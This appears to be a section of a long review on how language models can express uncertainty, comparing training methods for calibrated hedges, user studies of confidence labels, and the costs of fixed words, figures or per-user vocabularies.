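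Tao and colleagues sketch a similar method with only five levels of confidence, which would tolerate noise better. Most of the untrained models that Liu and Cohan studied couldn't distinguish many more than five levels anyway.

### Training towards the facts

Before FUT, Chaudhry, Thiagarajan and Gorur (2024) pursued a different target, factual calibration, in *Finetuning Language Models to Emit Linguistic Expressions of Uncertainty*. They worked with Google's Gemini 1.0 models. For each answer, they asked the model whether the answer was true or false and took the probability it gave to "true". They then corrected these scores using questions with known answers (2,000 for TriviaQA), so that answers scored at 0.8 were right about 80% of the time. Finally, they matched each score to a phrase in an eight-band table and fine-tuned the model on the hedged answers.

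The trained models' phrases matched their accuracy well on new questions from the same sets. Hedges worked best at the end of the answer, whereas FUT did better with hedges inside it. Chaudhry and colleagues suspect that an earlier hedge interferes with the model's choice of answer.

In their table, which also draws on a survey of how people read probability words, "likely" means 75–86%. In FUT's table it means 55–70%. If two companies each trained an assistant on "what people mean" by the word, users who switched between the assistants could be misled as badly as if there were no table.

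Band, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Linguistic Calibration of Long-Form Generations*, took on whole paragraphs and left the wording open. Their method has two stages:

- They sample many paragraphs on a topic from Llama 2 7B and have a stronger model merge them into one, with confidence statements based on how often each claim appears. They fine-tune the small model on these summaries.
- They then use reinforcement learning, in which the model makes attempts and training strengthens the ones that earn a high reward. A simulated reader sees only the paragraph and gives odds on the possible answers to a related question. The reward is the logarithm of the probability that the reader gave to the right answer.

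If the paragraph leads the reader to put 80% on the right answer, the reward is −0.22. At 20% it is −1.61, and at 1% it is −4.61, so a paragraph that confidently misleads the reader is penalized heavily. The trained model was much better calibrated than one trained only to be accurate, and at least as accurate, with both human and simulated readers. The improvement carried over to biomedical questions and short biographies, neither of which was in the training.

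Band and colleagues include one of these biographies, of the racing-car designer Rory Byrne, which mixes "I believe" with "75% confidence" and "50% likelihood" from one sentence to the next. A closed list would rule out most of these phrases. The method doesn't depend on this variety, though, and a company could penalise any hedge that isn't on its list. The simulated reader adds a reward based on what the text makes somebody believe, which a company could use to check whether its listed words work.

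### When the two aims conflict

If a model gives the same answers every time it is asked but only three quarters of them are right, no label satisfies both faithful and factual training. Faithful training labels all of these answers "certain" because the model never changes them, while factual training labels them "quite likely" to match their accuracy, and so teaches the model to hedge answers it gives consistently.

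A fixed vocabulary reduces the conflict when each word covers a wide range of probabilities. If a model's answers to some kind of question agree with each other 78% of the time and are right 60% of the time, both figures count as "likely" under ICD 203. In FUT's table, 78% is "quite likely" and 60% is "likely".

The conflict should be worst where models repeat popular errors. Chaudhry and colleagues tested their self-assessment scores on TruthfulQA, a set of questions designed to catch models that repeat human falsehoods. The scores were poor even after correction, and the researchers left TruthfulQA out of the training. The factual method therefore failed on the questions where a faithful model would most confidently mislead people.

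Eikema and colleagues argue that earlier stages of training should give the model correct beliefs, and that FUT should only make it report them. They add that training for accuracy puts new knowledge into the model and may overwrite what it believed before. This is a reasonable way to divide the work, and because FUT needs no answer key, a company could apply it to subjects where nobody has marked the answers. It fits less well with a published table, because an auditor would check the model's "likely" claims against the facts. A model with poor knowledge would fail that audit even if it reported its beliefs faithfully.

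### What came next

Liu, Caciularu and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning with Metacognitive Feedback Elicits Faithful Uncertainty Expression in LLMs*, reward both kinds of calibration at once, along with correct answers. Their model writes 32 attempts at each question and attaches a confidence score to every sentence. The attempts also serve as the sample for measuring agreement, which roughly halves the noise of FUT's nine comparisons. (They had tried 16 attempts and found the estimates less stable.)

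The new step is to have the model predict, for each attempt, what share of its confidence scores will fall within 0.10 of its measured confidence. Among attempts that are more faithful than average, training gives extra weight to those where this prediction was accurate. If three of four scores were close and the model had predicted half, the error is 0.25, and the bonus shrinks by only the square of that error, about 0.06. A separate model then rewrites the answer with hedges that match the scores.

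They tested the result against FUT and the metacognitive prompt on ten question sets, using a revised version of cMFG whose values can't be compared with FUT's own figures.

| Method | Llama 3.1 8B: faithfulness | Accuracy | Qwen3 8B: faithfulness | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 0.60 | 31% | 0.54 | 55% |
| Metacognitive prompt | 0.67 | 28% | 0.63 | 51% |
| FUT | 0.66 | 31% | 0.67 | 38% |
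| Ordinary reinforcement learning | 0.77 | 40% | 0.51 | 59% |
| With the prediction bonus, numbers | 0.84 | 41% | 0.83 | 57% |
| The same, rewritten in words | 0.82 | 41% | 0.83 | 57% |

FUT did no better than a good prompt on Llama and lowered Qwen's accuracy by 17 points. These figures come from a rival team, though it used FUT's published code and recommended settings. The team explains the results by saying that FUT works mainly on questions like those it was trained on. Its Qwen results don't fit this well, because two of FUT's lowest scores were on PopQA, its training set, and SimpleQA, a very similar dataset.

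Adding the prediction bonus raised Llama's faithfulness from 0.77 to 0.84, but the mismatch between the model's intrinsic confidence and its accuracy also grew, from 0.20 to 0.26 on a scale where 0 is perfect. With Qwen, the mismatch shrank. Liu and colleagues regard the trade-off as inherent and let product developers decide which goal to prioritize.

They also value variety. Human judges preferred the researchers' hedges to FUT's about 96% of the time for diversity, naturalness, helpfulness and fit with the context. They fault FUT for repeating the same phrases, which a fixed lexicon would do on purpose. Their design would still suit a fixed lexicon, because the table is used only at the rewriting stage and a company could change it without retraining the model.

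Retraining may not be necessary. *Retrieval-Augmented Linguistic Calibration* (Yeh, Dong and colleagues, 2026) leaves the answering model unchanged. It estimates the model's confidence in a finished answer, corrects the estimate using questions with known answers, finds the five hedges in a prepared lexicon that best match it, and has another model rewrite the sentence using them as a guide. This cut calibration error by up to 58%. When the rewriting model was given the target confidence without the lexicon, its wording matched the target much less closely. This is some of the better evidence for a list, at least for putting a number into words. However, language models rather than people scored the hedges in the lexicon, and the most reliable way of estimating confidence required 20 answers to every question.

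### Larger models, longer answers, conversations

The largest model that FUT tuned has 13 billion parameters, and Liu and colleagues trained none above 8 billion. They compared their small models with GPT-5, Gemini 3 Flash and Gemini 3.1 Pro, which they only prompted and which scored 0.61, 0.66 and 0.70. On this task, a small model with a little training can therefore outperform a more capable model that was only prompted. The maker of a frontier model could test more easily than a university whether the same training would raise that model's score to 0.83 or higher.

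FUT's method would need to change for long answers. It measures confidence by the absence of contradiction, which works when all ten answers address the same short question. In a biography, though, a model may invent an award that none of its other nine attempts mentions. Nothing contradicts the award, so its confidence is 100% and the table calls it "certain". Some later scoring methods count silence as half a contradiction, which would lower the confidence to 50%. Band and colleagues avoid the problem by counting how often a claim appears, so an invented claim that appears only once gets a low figure. *LoVeC* (2025) uses reinforcement learning to train a model to attach a confidence score to each sentence of a long answer. The reward favors scores that match the facts and can penalize a confident error more heavily than a hesitant one.

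Long answers also raise a question of style, because a table that requires a hedge for each claim would put a dozen hedges in a paragraph. This problem is harder to see in the 2026 tests, where the answers were still short, with a limit of 256 tokens for most models.

None of these experiments tested a conversation, and Eikema and colleagues list dialogue among the settings where their method is still untested. Once an assistant has said that a film came out in 1962, that answer becomes part of the input for its next reply, and the assistant may well repeat the date more consistently for that reason alone. Its measured confidence would then rise from "possible" to "very likely" without any new evidence. Researchers could check for this by measuring agreement on the same claim at the start of a conversation and again ten turns later.

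## Would numbers, free wording or an adjustable vocabulary serve users better?

An assistant that has learned to write "likely" for 72% already has the 72%. It could print the figure, or use it to choose some other wording. There are five main formats:

- a fixed word from a published table, such as "likely"
- the same word with its range, such as "likely (55–80%)"
- a figure alone, such as "72%"
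- free hedging, such as "I think so, but check the date"
- a word that matches what this particular user means by it

Most experiments on the first three tested readers of official reports, and chatbot users may behave differently. A large study of chatbot users appeared in October 2026.

### What chatbot users take "confidence" to mean

For *When Should I Trust This?* (2026), Warren, Eser and colleagues interviewed eight Americans, surveyed 1,000 and ran an experiment with 5,151. Four of the six researchers worked at Meta, which has its own chatbot.

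The interviewees, aged 16 to 29, looked at mock-ups of a chatbot answering a question about a medicine's side effects. Some labelled the answer "high" or "low" confidence, some gave a percentage, 85% or 30%, and some used a phrase such as "reliable sources agree". Everybody wanted to know how confident the chatbot was, and most preferred percentages because they seemed exact. But some took 85% as the chance that the answer was right, others as the share of the answer that was right, and others as the share that came from the cited source. One woman thought "high confidence" meant the chatbot had already checked the answer, so she wouldn't have to. Several people switched between interpretations within the hour.

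The interpretations lead to different behaviour. Suppose an answer contains ten claims and carries the label "85% confident". A user who takes this to mean that 85% of the answer is right will expect one or two bad claims and look for them. A user who takes it as the chance that the whole answer is right should be ready to throw all of it out. A lexicon wouldn't settle which meaning is intended, because it defines how large a probability is but not what the probability is about. The word "confidence" adds to the confusion, since the IPCC and ODNI use it for the quality of the evidence. Wording such as "There's an 85% chance that this dose is right" avoids the problem.

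In the survey, 79% of respondents rated it important to know when a chatbot isn't confident about health, compared with 59% for everyday questions such as recipes and 42% for games. But when they checked a chatbot's answers, they mostly looked things up elsewhere, and asking the chatbot how confident it was ranked near the bottom of their methods.

In the experiment, each participant saw a screenshot of one answer about caring for a snake plant, a physics calculation, or the dose of a blood-pressure drug. Some answers were badly wrong, such as advice to water the plant every day or to start on 500 mg of the drug instead of 100 mg. Depending on their group, participants saw the answer with no indicator, a confidence label, the label in a chat bubble, a percentage, icons for sources, or sources with a worded statement of confidence. The researchers assigned high and low confidence regardless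 of whether the answer was right.

Participants rated the accuracy of answers labelled high confidence at 3.77 out of 5 and those labelled low confidence at 3.62. They also rated correct answers at 3.77 and incorrect ones at 3.62. The meaningless confidence labels therefore affected ratings about as much as correctness did, and both effects were small. Most interviewees had preferred percentages, but these produced the lowest initial trust, slightly below plain labels and source icons.

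The researchers then told participants whether the answer was right, and the differences between indicators disappeared. That counts less against the indicators than it might seem, because people need a confidence label before they know whether the answer is right. Trust rose by 0.45 points on the five-point scale if the answer was right and fell by 1.42 if it was wrong, which is more worrying for a company that wants honest labels. An assistant that correctly puts 85% on its answers will get 15 in every 100 wrong, and users who react like this will trust it less after each mistake.

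Each participant saw one screenshot, so they couldn't discover whether answers marked "85%" were right 85% of the time, and the experiment doesn't show whether an indicator becomes useful with practice. Warren and colleagues also measured impressions, not decisions. Their labels were "high" or "low", so the study didn't test a vocabulary like the one in ICD 203.

Showing more uncertainty doesn't necessarily make users more careful. In *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal* (2026), people who saw no uncertainty cues rated their confidence in the AI's answers at 3.24 out of 5 and in their own at 4.28. People who saw cues attached to the relations within an answer were more confident in the AI's answers (3.52) and less confident in their own (4.09). These cues made the AI's reasoning easier to see, which may explain the higher confidence in it.

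### Words against figures

There is little research on how an AI should state its confidence. The review *Trust and interaction design in AI-enabled systems* found only three studies that varied this, with an average of 151 participants. Some of the best evidence still comes from studies of people reading what other people wrote.

In *Facilitating sender-receiver agreement in communicated probabilities*, Mandel and Irwin (2021) gave 1,202 people probabilities in words, numbers or both, and measured how closely their interpretations matched an official scheme. Numbers, alone or combined with words, did better than words alone on all three measures of agreement, which fits the gains from bracketed ranges in the Melbourne experiment. Readers also found it easier to tell low probabilities from high ones when they saw numbers.

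*Words or Numbers?* (2025) reports an experiment in which British participants valued an uncertain option less when its odds came in words, even if they had translated the word into the right probability. The design comes from research on ambiguity aversion, the preference for known odds over unknown ones. So a user who correctly reads "likely" as 70% may still treat a "likely" success as a worse prospect than a 70% one.

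People also combine words differently from numbers. If two advisers each say "70%", people tend to settle on something near 70%. If both say "rather likely", Strueder and Windschitl explain, people more often conclude that the event is likelier than either adviser said. This can be sensible when the advisers have separate evidence, such as two doctors who ran different tests. It makes much less sense when two assistants learned from much the same web pages, and no sense when one assistant is asked twice. If several companies shared a vocabulary, users would see more matching words to combine in this way.

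Some evidence favours words over numbers. *The Metacognitive Sensitivity of Verbal Expressions of Confidence in a Perceptual Decision* reports that when people said how sure they were of something they had perceived, their words separated right choices from wrong ones more reliably than their numbers did. One possible reason is that a person asked for a percentage may have to invent one. This finding doesn't establish whether language models have the same difficulty.

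The accuracy of an assistant's confidence figures probably matters more than the choice between words and figures. In *Too Sure for Our Own Good*, 184 people solved logic puzzles with an AI system's help, and well-calibrated confidence scores improved the accuracy of their decisions by 20%. By contrast, *Large Language Models are overconfident and amplify human bias* (2025), with 1,364 participants, found that showing a model's confidence beside its answer appeared to make people substantially surer of themselves. With feedback, people can learn to discount scores that are always too high, but many can't adjust when higher scores go with more mistakes.

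Free hedging affects users too. *I'm Not Sure, But…* (2024) had 404 people answer medical questions, some of them with help from a fictional AI search engine. When its answers began with phrases like "I'm not sure, but", people had less confidence in the system and agreed with it less often. In *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (2024), "I am not sure" left people much less confident than "I am somewhat sure", and long explanations left them more confident than short ones. Length would probably affect how people read a fixed vocabulary as well, since "likely" may sound surer after four fluent paragraphs than on its own.

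When 156 people played the word game Codenames with a simulated assistant, moderate hedging led to higher trust, satisfaction and performance than strong or weak hedging, regardless of how accurate the assistant was. If that result holds elsewhere, a company that adjusts its assistant's hedges to please users will make it sound moderately unsure whether or not its answers are reliable.

### Getting a figure out of a model

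A number helps only if the model can produce a good one. Tao and colleagues also asked their models to state their confidence as a number, and compared those numbers with the hedges the same models used when told to hedge. In the table, "gap" is again the mismatch between confidence and accuracy, and "sorting" is the chance that a right answer gets more confidence than a wrong one.

| Model and questions | Gap, hedges | Gap, numbers | Sorting, hedges | Sorting, numbers |
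|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 Mini, SimpleQA | 0.34 | 0.29 | 81% | 81% |
| GPT-5 Mini, Natural Questions | 0.21 | 0.32 | 60% | 74% |
| GPT-5 Mini, PopQA | 0.23 | 0.33 | 67% | 79% |
| gpt-oss-120b, SimpleQA | 0.63 | 0.56 | 56% | 73% |
| gpt-oss-120b, Natural Questions | 0.24 | 0.31 | 68% | 71% |
| gpt-oss-120b, PopQA | 0.25 | 0.31 | 72% | 74% |

In every row, the numbers separated right answers from wrong ones at least as well as the hedges did, and sometimes much better. But on the two easier sets of questions, the numbers were further than the hedges from the models' actual accuracy. A company can correct this by rescaling the numbers against questions with known answers. Poor separation is harder to fix, because rescaling can't distinguish right answers from wrong ones that carry the same hedge.

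Estimating confidence from repeated answers gave the smallest gap in all six rows. *Measurement Validity and Representation Dynamics of Confidence Signals in Large Language Models* (2026) reached a similar conclusion with open models. Agreement between samples was the most informative signal it measured, though it took about ten times as much computation. A model's stated confidence changed with how researchers asked for it. A company could generate the samples and then express the resulting confidence in any of the five formats.

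Asking a model directly for its confidence has another weakness. *Rescaling confidence* (2026) found that when models scored their confidence from 0 to 100, over 78% of the scores fell on just three round numbers. On a scale from 60 to 100, the scores still clustered near the top. A model that answers "85%" may therefore be choosing among very few levels, in which case a short list of words would lose almost no information.

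### What coarse words cost

The Brier score can measure the loss. It is the squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event occurred and 0 if it didn't. Lower scores are better, and always saying 50% gives a score of 0.25.

Suppose an event has probability *p* and a reader comes away believing *q*. With probability *p* the event occurs and the reader scores (1 − *q*)². Otherwise the reader scores *q*². On average:

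expected score = *p*(1 − *q*)² + (1 − *p*)*q*² = *p*(1 − *p*) + (*p* − *q*)²

The first term, *p*(1 − *p*), is unavoidable because it doesn't depend on what the reader believes. The second, (*p* − *q*)², comes from the reader's mistake.

Suppose an assistant uses the ICD 203 terms perfectly, and a reader who knows the table takes each word to mean the middle of its band. For probabilities spread evenly over a band of width *w*, the average squared distance from the middle is *w*² ÷ 12. The average over the seven ICD 203 bands, weighted by width, is about 0.003. The unavoidable part of the score averages about 0.17, so the coarse words make the score about 2% worse.

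Misunderstanding costs more. If the assistant means 80% and the reader hears 65%, as in Kejriwal's illustration, the loss is 0.15², or 0.0225, nearly seven times as much. The Melbourne figures allow a similar estimate for a reader without the table. For claims spread evenly over the "likely" band, the loss has three parts:

- 0.005 because the band is wide
- 0.017 because readers disagree with one another (a standard deviation of about 13 points)
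- 0.003 because the average reader hears 73%, where the middle of the band is 67.5%

The three parts add up to about 0.025. Only a fifth of that comes from the coarseness of the word, and the rest from readers' own interpretations of it. A range in brackets would remove most of that remainder if readers used it. A number alone would remove all three parts if readers took it at face value.

The assistant's errors can easily be larger than any of these. If it estimates a true probability of 70% from 20 sampled answers, sampling noise alone adds a loss of 0.7 × 0.3 ÷ 20, or about 0.01, which is twice the loss from the band's width. If it reports 100% for answers that are right 75% of the time, the loss is 0.0625 in any format.

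In *The Value of Precision in Probability Assessment*, Friedman, Baker and colleagues (2018) rounded 888,328 forecasts from a geopolitical forecasting tournament into the broader steps that common expressions imply, including the terms recommended to intelligence analysts. Rounding consistently made the forecasts less accurate, and this didn't depend on the most extreme ones, so the forecasters' finer distinctions contained information. An assistant's users would also lose information from rounding if the model's finer distinctions are informative. For example, calling both 57% and 79% "likely" hides a real difference if events the model puts at 79% come true more often than those it puts at 57%, but loses nothing if they come true equally often.

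The Brier score also makes mistakes about rare disasters look trivial. Suppose an accident has a 1% chance, and a reader takes "almost no chance" to mean 0.01%. The reader is wrong by a factor of a hundred, but the loss is only 0.0099², about 0.0001. By this measure, mistaking an 80% chance for 65% is about 230 times worse. A logarithmic penalty, like the one Duan and colleagues used, gives the two errors much closer scores, about 0.054 for the 80% chance and 0.036 for the accident.

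If a precaution costs £10 and the accident it prevents would cost £10,000, the precaution is worth buying whenever the chance of the accident is above 0.1%. Someone who believes the chance is 0.01% when it is really 1% saves £10 and takes on an expected loss of £100. If coarse words worsen the average Brier score only slightly, that is therefore a reason to accept them for questions about football or the weather, but a poor reason to accept them for drug interactions.

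### What a figure implies

The usual complaint about numbers is false precision. Listeners normally understand that a round number like "80%" is approximate, but *Anthropomimetic Uncertainty* (2025), a paper on what models' statements of uncertainty lack, warns that figures from a machine can suggest a precision they don't have. A figure like "73%" is the worst case, because people would assume the machine had calculated it. Rounding to the nearest ten would help and, by the same formula, would lose less than 0.001.

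Valentine (2026) argues in *Probability, in public communication, is not just "a report of subjective uncertainty"* that the public can misread an expert's percentage. Suppose an AI researcher says there is a 20% chance of AI killing everyone. Among people used to talking this way, that means something like "it seems unlikely but far from impossible". But most percentages that ordinary people meet, such as rain forecasts, surgical risks and polls, come from a well-understood procedure, and they assume that an expert's figure does too. Valentine compares the researcher to a financial adviser who tells a client that a portfolio has a 0.05% chance of going bust and later admits to having guessed. The client would be angry even if 0.05% was the adviser's sincere opinion.

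Valentine is writing about people, but the point probably applies more strongly to computers, because everybody expects them to calculate. An assistant's number may even come from a calculation, such as counting how many sampled answers agree, but the user will take it for a record of how often such answers have been right. A company can supply that record for questions about film directors, where it has thousands of marked answers, but not for next year's election or whether a particular landlord will return a deposit.

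He offers four ways around the problem and thinks none of them very good:

- Explain that there is no good model and then give the number. The explanation tends to get lost when somebody quotes it.
- Use vague words, and lose the estimate.
- Quote a survey of experts instead of a personal figure.
- Decline to give a probability, and convey hardly anything.

A figure such as "20%" can suggest a calculation even when it is a judgement. An assistant is better placed than a researcher to explain this, because it can repeat the explanation to each user. But users can paste the figure into a message without the explanation, as easily as journalists can quote it. A fixed word suggests a calculation less strongly, so it partly avoids the problem. Adding the numerical range in brackets helps users understand the word, but it also makes the estimate look more like a calculation.

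Words like "unlikely" also suggest what to do, so some psychologists recommend using numbers for forecasts and reasoned arguments for advice. An assistant that followed this recommendation would give the chance of an illness as a number and separately tell the user whether to see a doctor.

The Cipher Brief's *After the Intelligence Cycle*, by practitioners who build AI-based intelligence programmes, argues for "calibrated, quantified probability rather than verbal estimate". In their system, analysts record each judgement as structured data when they make it, including how reliable a source is and how much weight it deserves, and nobody revises the record afterwards. Once the outcome is known, the system can compute a Brier score and trace an error to a particular weighting. The practitioners note that this makes accuracy measurable, which isn't the same as making analysts more accurate,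 and that they don't yet have a long track record.

This answers Valentine's objection, because the figure would have a known procedure and a record behind it. The answer is much weaker for a figure that a chatbot makes up on the spot. The probabilities come from the recorded judgements of human analysts, and the practitioners refuse to let AI replace those judgements because they say a model's account of its own reasoning isn't a reliable record of how it reached a conclusion. A company could borrow the method by logging its assistant's forecasts and scoring them once the outcomes are known. If the forecasts were figures, it could check whether events given a 75% chance happen more often than events given 60%, which it couldn't do if the log recorded both as "likely".

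### A vocabulary for each user

If most of the loss comes from people giving the same phrase different meanings, the assistant could learn what each user means by it. In *You Say "Probable" and I Say "Likely"*, Karelitz and Budescu (2004) developed ways to convert one person's probability phrases into the phrases another person would use for the same chance, and compared how well the methods brought the two people into agreement.

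An assistant could adjust its vocabulary to each user. It would ask a new user for the lowest, highest and most typical percentage they associate with each of about seven words, store the answers in a table, and use that table to choose the word for each estimate. Suppose Anna thinks "likely" covers 65–85% and Ben thinks it covers 50–70%, with "very likely" above that. For a 75% chance, Anna would read "likely" and Ben "very likely", and both would have roughly the right probability in mind.

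Adapting the vocabulary to each user looks technically manageable. Eikema and colleagues suggest that their method could match hedges to each user's own meanings, and any system that chooses its words in a final rewriting step could keep a separate table for each user. Perfect matching would remove the 0.017 and 0.003 from the loss for "likely" and leave the loss from the band's width.

An adjustable vocabulary wouldn't work perfectly, because the same person may also interpret a word differently depending on the subject. Even weather forecasters read "chance" differently for a sprained ankle and a dangerous reaction to a flu shot. A table of meanings that a user filled in with no subject in mind may be wrong for a question about a biopsy, and few people would fill in a separate one for medicine.

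Personal tables would also make answers harder to share. If Ben forwards his answer to Anna, she will take "very likely" to mean a chance well above 75%. A couple who asked about the same mortgage on two phones could get different words for the same probability and argue over them. An auditor testing what the assistant means by "likely" would need each user's table, which is personal data.

Translating an assistant's estimates into each user's own vocabulary may add little. Translation is useful between two people because the speaker may have no number in mind, but an assistant that translates already has one. It could say "75%", which needs no questionnaire and means the same to Anna and Ben, even if one forwards it to the other. Translation would mainly help people who dislike or struggle with percentages, and they are also the least likely to enjoy assigning percentages to seven words.

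A company could instead infer what users take the words to mean by watching how they react, but reactions also depend on what is at stake. A user who books a taxi after reading that a train will "probably" be late may have an important meeting. The company could also offer a setting, with words by default and figures for anyone who wants them. OpenAI's rules already allow users to ask for percentages. However, a setting only helps users who think to change it.
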